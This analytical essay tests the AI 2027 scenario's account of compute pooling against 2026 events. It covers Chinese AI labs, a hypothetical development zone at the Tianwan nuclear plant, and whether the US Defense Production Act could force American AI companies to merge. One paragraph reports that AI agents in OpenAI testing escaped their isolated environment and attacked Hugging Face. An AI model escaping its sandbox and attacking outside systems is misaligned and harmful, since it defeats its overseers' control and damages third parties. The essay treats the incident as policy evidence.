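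Some of Beijing's actions also fit the scenario better than the speech does. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and investors value it partly because they expect the state to support it. Central and local governments are seeking shares in other AI start-ups. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to the best ones. But the labs' leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. He thinks the labs may not have heard about the plan yet, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than it sounds.

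Beijing has also changed course quickly before. Loke recalls that within weeks of the 2018 US sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, Xi was telling scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies, and a debate followed about which parts of the chip supply chain to move to China. A comparable shock in AI, such as an American model that could disable Chinese networks, could persuade Beijing that the hawks are right.

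For now, the evidence for openness and wide use of AI seems stronger because it includes how labs and local governments behave as well as what Xi says. The evidence against it mostly shows that Beijing could change course. Owning part of DeepSeek is also very different from giving it other companies' chips.

Graylin and colleagues describe no order to pool compute. They report that one leading lab, Moonshot, has allegedly used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, that another, Zhipu, has trained a model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models. They also expect the government to work with chipmakers to allocate new production of advanced chips, which would let it favour one project later. But their account draws on a conference, where visitors would be unlikely to learn of a secret decision. Visitors could also easily miss the scenario's first step, in which companies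 share research ideas.

### The American events of 2026

In AI 2027, the US government does little in 2026 beyond signing a defence contract with OpenBrain. The absence of a merger by late November 2026 therefore fits the scenario, but it would also fit almost any other theory. In the story, a safety scare brings government oversight, then a slowdown, then a lost lead, and finally the merger. Washington's reactions to similar events are more useful evidence than the absence of a merger.

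An early safety scare came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Loke points out that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model after an American one refused to help. People in the US technology industry later called for slower development. Trump and Xi both rejected the idea, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). In the scenario, officials sit on the committee that votes to slow down, and the slowdown makes a merger necessary. In 2026 the White House did not support slowing down.

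Government oversight took a much weaker form than in AI 2027, where officials get votes on how OpenBrain uses its models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

The following week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. It will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and the AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

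In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators". This resembles the advice the fictional president receives in February 2027. The administration has put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, but it still wants private companies to build the technology.

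The two governments have also started talking about AI. In the scenario, China's approaches in 2027 produce no agreement, and the two sides reach a deal only later. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the White House expected the first meeting by November. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, though VOA notes that no written statement included this.

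Talks could weaken the motive for pooling compute if they made each side less afraid of falling behind. But these agreements cover accidents and weapons, and don't limit how fast either country develops AI or how much compute it uses. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Washington will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

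None of these events moved compute from one AI company to another. The closest the US has come to pooling compute is the Genesis Mission, a science programme. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are putting more than a billion dollars into it. A platform called National Compute will gather capacity from laboratories and cloud providers and let researchers buy as much as they need. The platform is meant to reach 2 gigawatts by 2030, about the power that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025. But it will spread compute among many scientists, whereas the scenario's merger takes compute from several companies and gives it to one.

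Americans argued about nationalizing AI companies in 2026, but for reasons that had little to do with China. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that such a dangerous technology is too important to leave to a few very rich owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people make the same case for central control in every technological revolution, in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth.

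The White House in AI 2027 also worries about a private company's power. This leads only to the oversight committee in the scenario, but it could matter more in practice. A government that owned large stakes in several AI companies would find it easier to merge them later, because their chief executives would be less able to refuse. It could then pool their compute while the US was still well ahead of China, a case the rule doesn't cover.

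## China's development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China pools its compute in two ways. Its AI companies begin to work as one collective, using their existing data centres. The government also builds a new site, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear plant in Jiangsu province, on the east coast, and sends most of the country's new chips there. In 2026 the collective matters more, because the zone still has few chips. By August 2027 the zone holds most of China's compute.

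### Working together without moving

The companies in the collective share only ideas at first. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide tasks among their data centres.

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, but a campus that generates synthetic data needs only a copy of the model and can send its text to the other campuses whenever it finishes. The companies can therefore get much of the benefit of pooling their chips without moving them.

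The zone contains a large new data centre for DeepCent, and secure housing and offices where the country's best researchers will eventually live and work. In mid-2026 it has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to take at least a year to get enough chips to use it. One or two American companies still have more compute in total, spread over several sites.

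China builds the zone mainly for security. By February 2027 the government has cut the zone's connections to outside networks and split the staff into groups that know little about each other's work. Companies would struggle to do this at data centres that serve customers over the internet. But one failure could stop the whole project, so DeepCent works more cautiously.

Sending new chips to the zone also lets the government avoid a fight with companies over the chips they already have. China's stock roughly doubles each year in the scenario. If 80 per cent of the new chips go to the zone, then after one doubling it has 40 per cent of the country's compute without taking any existing chips from companies. Companies would still miss out on chips they had hoped to buy, which they might resent just as much.

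### How much of its compute China pools

The table shows how China pools its compute over the course of the story. The national totals for February and August 2027 follow from the zone's size and its share of the country's compute. The December total comes from Dean.

| Date in the story | National stock (H100e) | New chips going to the zone | Compute in the zone | Pooled compute elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
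| Mid-2026 | 3 million | over 80% | no figure | almost 50% |
| February 2027 | 5 million | 80% | 40% (2 million H100e, 2 GW) | no figure |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million | close to 100% | 60% (5 million H100e, 4 GW) | 15% |
| December 2027 | 12–13 million | no figure | all of DeepCent's compute | none |

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why the first figures are no higher than 50 per cent of existing compute and 80 per cent of new chips. The other half of existing compute runs services across the economy, especially the algorithms that choose what people see on websites and social networks. Much of it also sits in small clusters far apart. Companies had already ordered many of the new chips for other purposes and don't want to give everything to a national effort.

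These reasons seem sound, but 50 per cent is probably too high for mid-2026. It is well above the 20 per cent that Dean gives for frontier AI in late 2024, which several companies shared. In mid-2026, when almost half of China's compute is supposedly used for the collective, its members share only ideas, and each company still decides what its own machines do. The pooled fraction is therefore only DeepCent's own share at that point, and it approaches 50 per cent towards the end of the year.

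The February figures don't quite add up either. China's stock grows by 2 million H100e, from 3 million in mid-2026 to 5 million in February 2027. Eighty per cent of that growth is 1.6 million, or 32 per cent of the national stock, but the story gives the zone 2 million, or 40 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues justify the 2 million by noting that China's compute has doubled since early 2026. That would mean 2.5 million H100e of new chips, 80 per cent of which is 2 million, but some of those chips arrived before the zone existed.

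The figure could still be right if DeepCent moved 400,000 H100e of older machines to Tianwan, or if the zone received every new chip after mid-2026. The scenario is inconsistent about that rate, which passes 90 per cent by the end of 2026 in one footnote but is still 80 per cent in late 2026 in another.

The error has almost disappeared by August because China's stock grows so fast. If the zone had 1.6 million H100e in February and received all of the 3.3 million that China added by August, it would have 4.9 million, or 59 per cent of the national stock, compared with 60 per cent in the story.

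A larger question is whether China could get that many chips. It would have to add 3.3 million H100e in six months, more than four times the rate at which it added compute in the year to mid-2026. World production in Dean's figures grows only about threefold over the same period. China would need to increase its supply faster than the rest of the world in a year when the United States tightens its export controls.

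Kokotajlo and colleagues give no figure for the compute that DeepCent uses outside the zone in February, but a rough estimate is possible. OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent at that point, and Dean puts the leading American company's average use in early 2027 at 7 million H100e. DeepCent would then have 3.5 million, or 70 per cent of the national stock, with 1.5 million outside the zone. Half of China's compute in mid-2026 was also 1.5 million, and the 15 per cent outside the zone in August is about 1.25 million. So the older data centres contribute about the same amount throughout, and nearly all the growth in pooled compute comes from new chips.

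In the main text, almost all of China's compute is working for DeepCent in August 2027, except for chips at sites without hardened security. But the footnote's figures of 60 and 15 per cent add up to 75, which leaves a quarter of the country's compute outside the project. The footnote is probably more reliable, because its figures give DeepCent close to 10 per cent of the world's compute, the share stated in the story. If "almost all" meant 95 per cent, DeepCent would have 7.9 million H100e instead of 6.25 million.

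By December, in the slowdown ending, DeepCent works entirely from the zone. If every new chip since August has gone there, the zone has about 9 or 10 million H100e, or 72 to 75 per cent of the national stock. This share is no larger than DeepCent's in August, because the project has given up its older sites. Dean projects a higher share, with 90 per cent of China's compute going to frontier AI by the end of 2027. The difference is about 2 million H100e, which DeepCent could gain only by taking machines that were serving the rest of the economy or by continuing to use sites that it leaves in the story.

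### Making mixed chips work together

These figures all count compute at its rated speed, which a Chinese project would struggle to reach. In the story, China gets 1.5 million H100e in the year to mid-2026 from about 3 million chips of at least three kinds. An American company could get the same compute from 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units. Using fifteen times as many chips requires many more connections between them and adds more parts that can fail.

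Mixing chips of different speeds can also waste compute. If a project splits a training run equally among 1,000 chips worth 1 H100e each and 1,000 worth 0.4, the faster chips finish early and wait. The cluster then runs at the speed of 2,000 slow chips, or 800 H100e, even though its chips total 1,400 H100e. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving the faster chips more work or by using each kind of chip for a separate job. The collective can assign separate jobs fairly easily, since its companies already divide tasks among campuses.

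Software adds to the difficulty. Most AI code uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, which Chinese chips don't run. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent's training code is therefore more complicated, slower and more likely to crash. DeepCent also trails American companies in methods for keeping a large cluster busy, such as loading data, scheduling jobs and combining results from different chips.

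In the scenario, most of this penalty disappears within about a month. DeepCent has just stolen Agent-2, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the remaining work mostly takes effort and testing, which suits an AI almost as good as the best human research engineers. DeepCent's machines soon run nearly as reliably as American ones and do nearly as much useful work relative to their rated speed.

This is plausible for the software. An engineer can measure how fast a cluster runs, change the code and measure again, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 could do this in parallel. But DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on the same awkward mixture of chips, and tests on a large cluster take time no matter how quickly the AI writes code. Better software also doesn't reduce the number of chips or the electricity they need.

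Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say how large the penalty was before Agent-2 reduced it. A lasting penalty would matter a good deal. If DeepCent's machines did a fifth less useful work than American ones of the same rated speed, pooling 75 per cent of China's compute would yield only as much useful work as pooling 60 per cent at American efficiency.

Graylin and colleagues reported that the Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia hardware, which suggests that the penalty is hard to remove. The labs may rely on it partly because good Chinese chips are scarce, whatever the quality of the software. Zhipu's Huawei-trained model shows that training on Chinese chips is possible, at least with one kind of chip.

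### Electricity at the real Tianwan

Tianwan is a real nuclear plant in the port city of Lianyungang. According to World Nuclear News' *Key commissioning tests completed at Tianwan 7*, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) owns 50 per cent of the plant, China Power Investment Corporation owns 30 per cent, and Jiangsu Guoxin Group owns 20 per cent. Russia supplied the first four reactors and is supplying units 7 and 8, while units 5 and 6 are Chinese designs.

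An existing plant is a sensible choice for the story because building a new one would take too long. Construction of unit 7 began in May 2021, and the unit first sent power to the grid in October 2026, more than five years later. Interfax's *В Китае ввели в эксплуатацию энергоблок №7 АЭС "Тяньвань"* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that unit 7 began commercial operation on 2 December and that unit 8 is planned to launch in early 2027.

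In the scenario, Tianwan is the world's largest nuclear plant in mid-2026, but it will not be the largest until units 7 and 8 are both finished, according to World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Steam Supply*. Its capacity in mid-2026 was about 6.6 gigawatts (GW). This total uses ratings for units 1 and 2 from Global Energy Monitor's *Tianwan nuclear power plant* and for units 3 and 6 from World Nuclear Association's *Tianwan 3* and *Tianwan 6*, and assumes that unit 4 matches unit 3 and unit 5 matches unit 6. Unit 7 adds 1.265 GW, according to Enerdata's *1.2 GW Tianwan-7 nuclear reactor enters commissioning stage*. The total is now about 7.9 GW and will reach 9.1 GW with unit 8.

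The plant's nominal capacity is enough for the zone, but the plant already has other customers. The zone would need 2 GW in February 2027, a quarter of the plant's present capacity, and 4 GW in August, 44 per cent of the capacity of all eight units. The two new units together could supply about 2.5 GW, enough for the zone in February if both were ready. By August the government would have to take another 1.5 GW from homes and factories in eastern China. Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project* puts the output of the complete plant at more than 70 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and running the zone at 4 GW all year would use about half of that.

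The zone might also need far more power than the story gives it. The story's figures imply 1 kilowatt per H100e in February and 0.8 in August. Dean's world averages are 0.7 for 2026 and 0.55 for 2027, so the scenario implies that Chinese chips use about 45 per cent more power than average for the same compute. Epoch AI's data on chip owners imply that they use about two and a half times the average. At that rate, 5 million H100e would need nearly 7 GW, or three-quarters of the finished plant's capacity. A zone full of smuggled Nvidia chips would need less, but the zone in the story also has to take most of Huawei's output.

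There is no public sign of an AI data centre at Tianwan. World Nuclear News, Global Times and Interfax covered unit 7 from testing to its first commercial power, and none mentions one. Interfax reports that the unit sells its electricity to the national grid at a price the authorities set. A 2 GW data centre would be hard to hide because satellites could photograph its large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but a plan to build one could be kept secret.

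China's nuclear industry wants to supply power for AI. In March 2026, Lu Tiezhong, the chairman of CNNC's power company, proposed to a national advisory body that nuclear energy become the reliable backbone of the country's computing infrastructure, according to *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech* (Zheng, 2026). A month later, *China explores nuclear power to drive AI* (Ma and Chen, 2026) described the country as still exploring the idea.

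*核能与算力中心低碳协同发展模式初探* (马 and 杨, 2025), a paper by two employees of CNNC subsidiaries, discusses two ways for reactors to supply computing centres. A centre can buy nuclear power through the electricity market, or a reactor can supply it directly, off the grid. 马 and 杨 see obstacles in policy, regulation, technology, cost and the market. A decision by the General Secretary could remove the policy and regulatory obstacles, but probably not the others.

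The closest real counterpart to the zone is a planned industrial park for nuclear power and computing in Hainan, an island province in the far south (Gizmochina, 2026). Hainan is also the site of Linglong One, a small reactor that should produce about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 114 megawatts. If the park used all of that power, it could run about 140,000 H100e at the story's 0.8 kilowatts each, or 3 per cent of what the zone has in August 2027.

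### What the Chinese state is building

The government's best-known data-centre programme, Eastern Data, Western Compute, spreads data centres out. It began in 2022 and moves data processing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheaper land and power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank, tracks the programme's investors and the progress of its regional hubs. One of the programme's clusters is in Zhongwei, in the inland region of Ningxia, where the state-owned utility Datang opened a 500-megawatt solar plant in May, according to *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han). A solar plant that size produces perhaps 100 megawatts on average, which is little compared with the needs of a zone that uses gigawatts.

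In March 2026 the government's annual work report adopted a policy called computing-power synergy, which requires very large AI clusters and their power supply to grow together. The reasoning is similar to that behind a zone at a nuclear plant, but officials are testing the policy mostly with wind and solar power. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes one trial, an underwater data centre off Shanghai that runs directly on offshore wind and uses the sea for cooling.

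Local governments compete to host such projects. The Nantong government's *Rudong's energy resources drive green intelligent computing hub* (2026) reports that Rudong, a county in the same province as Tianwan, held a conference in August to promote its port as a site for computing. The county has nearly 8.3 GW of renewable capacity, about the same as Tianwan's nuclear capacity, though wind and solar plants produce much less electricity over a year. The promotion doesn't show that anyone will build there, but it does show why a national zone would meet resistance, since officials whose careers depend on local growth want the data centres in their own counties.

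One project does aim to concentrate compute. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that developers are turning rice fields on a 760-acre island at Wuhu, on the Yangtze, into a site for data centres. It describes the site as part of a 37-billion-dollar plan that an executive at one supplier compared to Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project. At Dean's 2026 cost of 20,000 dollars per H100e, 37 billion dollars would buy 1.85 million H100e, or only about 1.2 million if export controls make compute 60 per cent more expensive in China, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

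Even so, that would be a sizeable fraction of the zone's 2 million in February 2027, so the Chinese government could probably build such a site if it wanted one. But the Wuhu servers are meant to run finished models for many customers in the wealthy cities nearby, whereas in the scenario one lab uses the whole site to develop new models.

The planned national computing network is closer to the story's collective. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the plan continues work on a National Unified Computing Power Network with state-backed scheduling platforms. The network would pool compute across the country and send each job to suitable machines. She sees the network as a response to export controls, meant to get more output from the chips China already has.

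The network and the collective both send jobs to data centres with different owners, but for different purposes. The network offers compute rather like electricity, from a shared supply that anyone can buy from. The East Asian Institute's *China's AI Takes Off* (2026) describes the country's computing network as part of a drive to use AI throughout the economy. Pooling compute this way could make it cheaper for every user without increasing the share available to the largest project.

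A scheduling system could still make the kind of pooling in the scenario easier later. Officials would know which data centres had spare chips and of what kind, and they could give one lab's jobs priority. But the owners would first have to connect their machines, and a company such as ByteDance, which uses its chips to recommend videos to its customers, has little reason to give up control of them.

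China also has real development zones that work on advanced AI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a project in Wuhan that involves an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone. The project aims to build artificial general intelligence by combining large models trained on fixed data with agents that learn by interacting with the physical world. As in the scenario, the partners include a research institute, a chip company and local authorities. But the project is testing a method that could reduce the need for ever larger models, and the plan is to spread that method nationwide instead of gathering researchers and chips in one place.

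### The companies' own plans

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain who would pay for the zone. At Dean's prices, its 5 million H100e in August 2027 would cost about 85 billion dollars, or around 135 billion if Chinese buyers pay 60 per cent more. The large technology companies would have to supply some of the chips. Dean expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to own about 8 million H100e at the end of 2027, out of a national total of 12 or 13 million. If the zone holds at least 60 per cent of that total, it would need about 3 million H100e from these four companies even if it held everyone else's chips.

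So far Alibaba is spending its money on its own business. It has set aside more than $53 billion for AI over several years, much of which should go to data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Teams With China's Nuclear Leader to Power AI Expansion* (2026). It has also formed a venture with CNNC, the largest owner of Tianwan's operator. If a Chinese tech company builds next to a reactor, it could likely happen through this partnership. But Alibaba would be securing electricity for itself, as American companies do when they sign contracts with nuclear plants. Bloomberg also notes that government policy has favoured solar and wind for data centres.

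DeepSeek is the most obvious model for DeepCent. Forkast reports that it plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in late 2026 and start trading in the second quarter of 2027, when the story's zone would be filling with chips. DeepSeek's annual revenue is approaching $500 million, enough to buy about 25,000 H100e at Dean's 2026 price, so it would need a great deal of outside money to fill a site like Tianwan.

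DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot, which has raised $3.5 billion, both have state-backed investors. But Beijing has not merged the leading laboratories, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still have separate plans. In the scenario, the laboratories have not merged by mid-2026 either.

It is harder to tell whether the state has started directing chips to favoured companies, because officials can influence who gets Huawei's output without announcing it. Graylin and colleagues expect the government to help allocate new production. DeepSeek's listing might give some evidence, since a company that sells shares in Shanghai has to describe its main suppliers and its dealings with its owners. A large gift of state compute should appear in the filing, unless DeepSeek were allowed to withhold it as a state secret.

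## The merger of the US AI companies

Most of the concentration of American compute in *AI 2027* happens before the government intervenes. Dean expects the leading company's share of the world's AI compute to grow three- or fourfold, from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 per cent at the end of 2027, whereas the merger in the slowdown ending multiplies OpenBrain's share by only 2.5. Because the world's stock also grows about tenfold over the same three years, the leading company ends up with about 40 times the compute it started with.

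### How one company gets a fifth of the world's compute

AI developers' revenue from their models grows fast, so they and the cloud companies that build for them can buy most of the new chips without anyone ordering other users to give up theirs. Google and Meta also shift more of their own chips to advanced AI, going from about 30 per cent of their fleets to 90 and 80 per cent respectively. Other American users' share of the world's compute falls from 23 per cent in late 2024 to 11 per cent three years later, but they still have about five times as much compute as before because the total has grown.

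Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is consistent with Dean's forecast that the leading company would have only 9 per cent at that point, and OpenAI had slightly more than that.

| Date | Leading company, forecast by Dean | OpenAI, from Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
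| End of 2024 | 5% (460,000 H100e) | about 400,000 H100e |
| End of 2025 | 9% (1.6 million) | 10–15% (1.7 million) |
| End of 2026 | 14% (5.3 million) | 6.8 million if growth continues |
| End of 2027 | 15–20% (15–20 million) | 19% (27 million) if growth continues |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1.7 million on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and on the Nvidia chips OpenAI was probably renting. The percentage is less certain than the amount because chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but data centres were probably running only 12 to 16 million of them.

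The figures for 2026 and 2027 in the last column are extrapolations. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's grew about threefold in 2025. If both rates continue, OpenAI will have 27 million of the 144 million H100e in operation at the end of 2027. This is similar to OpenAI's own plans, which expect "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and to Dean's figure of about 10 gigawatts for the leading company.

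A share of about 20 per cent therefore seems on track, though the trend covers only two years of one company's growth. It also depends on spending that will approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, and Epoch AI warns that this spending may not keep growing. Some crowding out is already visible in the price of renting AI chips, which rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

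The assumption that one American company will be clearly ahead is harder to defend. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals start out 3 to 9 months behind. But according to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent of OpenAI's, and some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A president who wanted to merge two companies of equal size would have to decide which one took over the other.

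### The terms of the deal

In the slowdown ending, the president merges the companies under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the merger is possible only because the companies' leaders cooperate. The leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for the compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new system of governance.

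The merger transfers far more wealth than the token payments suggest. On Dean's path, the world has about 90 million H100e in November 2027, and the five companies give up 27 million, or 30 per cent. At his 2027 cost of 15,000 dollars per H100e, this compute is worth about 400 billion dollars. The chief executives get seats in exchange, but their shareholders get almost nothing, while OpenBrain is worth 10 trillion dollars by February 2028. The other companies' shareholders would have a strong reason to sue, whatever their chief executives had promised.

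This part of the story is easy to repair, because OpenBrain could pay with its own shares. The 400 billion dollars would be 4 per cent of its 10 trillion dollar valuation. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same idea a few months later in the scenario, when OpenBrain can buy car factories with a fraction of a per cent of its equity.

The merged project answers to an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules for the company's AI. The committee's orders outrank those of any one project leader, whose orders outrank everyone else's. Committee members and their staff can read the logs of all conversations with the AI, except those of ordinary consumers, so that no member can secretly use the AI to plot against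 the others.

These rules are meant to prevent a power grab, which a few of the people involved are fantasising about, but they are less clear about ordinary disagreements. If the full committee must be unanimous, any executive can block a change to the Spec. If a majority is enough, ten officials could outvote five executives. The executives would surely insist on settling the voting rule before giving up their companies for these seats.

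### From 20 to 50 per cent

The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, which increases the US pooled fraction from 0.29 to 0.71.

Dean's figures for the end of 2027 can account for the extra 30 points. He has Google using 16 per cent of the world's compute for advanced AI, xAI 12 per cent and Meta 6 per cent. His other figures leave up to 11 per cent for Anthropic. Together these companies have between 34 and 45 per cent, so OpenBrain would need to buy between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their compute, which fits the story's phrase "most of their compute".

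Another 20 points of American compute stay out of the merger, partly because they are in small clusters. A small cluster needs much the same guards and network controls as a large one, so securing many small ones would cost a lot for little compute. In Dean's forecast, about 15 points stay with other American users and with Google's and Meta's ordinary business, such as recommending videos. The merged companies would keep the remaining 5 points for other purposes.

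An earlier merger would have given the merged company a much smaller share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers together had perhaps 35 to 45 per cent of it. If OpenAI had bought the same fraction of its rivals' compute as OpenBrain does, it would have had between 27 and 41 per cent. OpenBrain's 50 per cent share in the story therefore depends on the market concentrating compute for two more years.

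The speed of the merger is more doubtful than its size. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company, and it takes until late 2027 to reach a level meant to stop foreign governments. The data centres it buys in November would have to reach the same level within weeks. AI 2027 leaves out the sites that would be too hard to secure, but it doesn't explain why the others could be secured so quickly.

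OpenBrain would also have to run its software on several kinds of chip, including those Google designs for itself. Using a mix of chips causes DeepCent serious trouble in the story, but Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no such trouble for OpenBrain. OpenBrain could probably manage this, since Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

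The DPA has three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president give orders to companies, Title III lets him offer them money to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions. The original act also had a Title II, which let the president requisition private property. That power was the closest match to what the merger in the story would require, but it lapsed in 1953.

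Recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) more for funding than for issuing orders. The Trump administration invoked the act's funding provision, Title III, for several energy projects in April 2026, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a further plan to fund gas and diesel production. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries. But Title III could not pay for the merger. The Pentagon requested about 30 billion dollars for all DPA activities in the 2027 budget year, enough to buy 2 million H100e at Dean's 2027 price, and it wants to spend much of the money on chemicals, minerals and missiles.

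The president would therefore have to rely on Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote while the Pentagon was threatening to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The first power lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. The second power is much broader, because it lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used it to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military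 appeals judge, who found that presidents have otherwise barely used the allocation power since Korea.

The government has used the DPA on AI companies only in a milder way. The Biden administration invoked Title VII to make them report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, in an order since rescinded. This makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but requiring reports is very different from making a company give up a data centre.

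Of the president's options, making cloud companies rent compute to OpenBrain would have the strongest legal basis. Under the rules for priority orders, a defence contractor passes its priority on to its suppliers. OpenBrain has a defence contract, so it could demand compute from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which already rent it out, ahead of their other customers.

A forced sale would be harder to defend. Federal rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and Google doesn't sell working data centres to its competitors. The government could point to the broad wording of the allocation power, but its opponents would cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's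 emergency tariffs.

The president would also have to show that compute is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without serious disruption to the civilian market. Rising rental prices would help show scarcity, but it would be harder to argue that closing five companies' AI projects is the least disruptive option.

The Defense Production Act does not let the president merge companies or assign seats on a committee. Title VII might help if the companies agreed. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among competitors, who then get some protection from antitrust law, and set up a pool of executives to call into public service. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

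The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of a stopgap law, moved Title I's expiration from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). To use Title I in November 2027, a president would need Congress to renew it again.

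Congress might add limits when it extends the Defense Production Act. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This restriction would probably not stop the merger, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### If a company sues

Refusing can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to obey under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts sometimes grant these within days. Even a short suspension would damage the plan in the story, because DeepCent catches up within about a month.

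A refusal by Google would matter more than one by Anthropic. Without Anthropic's compute, OpenBrain could still reach 50 per cent by taking nearly everything from Google, xAI and Meta. Without Google's, it would reach only 38 to 49 per cent even if it took everything from the others. Google also owns most of the compute it uses, so the government couldn't get most of it by negotiating with another owner.

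The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 is the closest real test so far. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that it could lead to a massive legal fight. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim argue that using the Defense Production Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

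The government's retreat suggests that it doubted it would win, or that it thought the other punishment would work better. But other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. A president who negotiated with five companies separately might persuade most of them in the same way.

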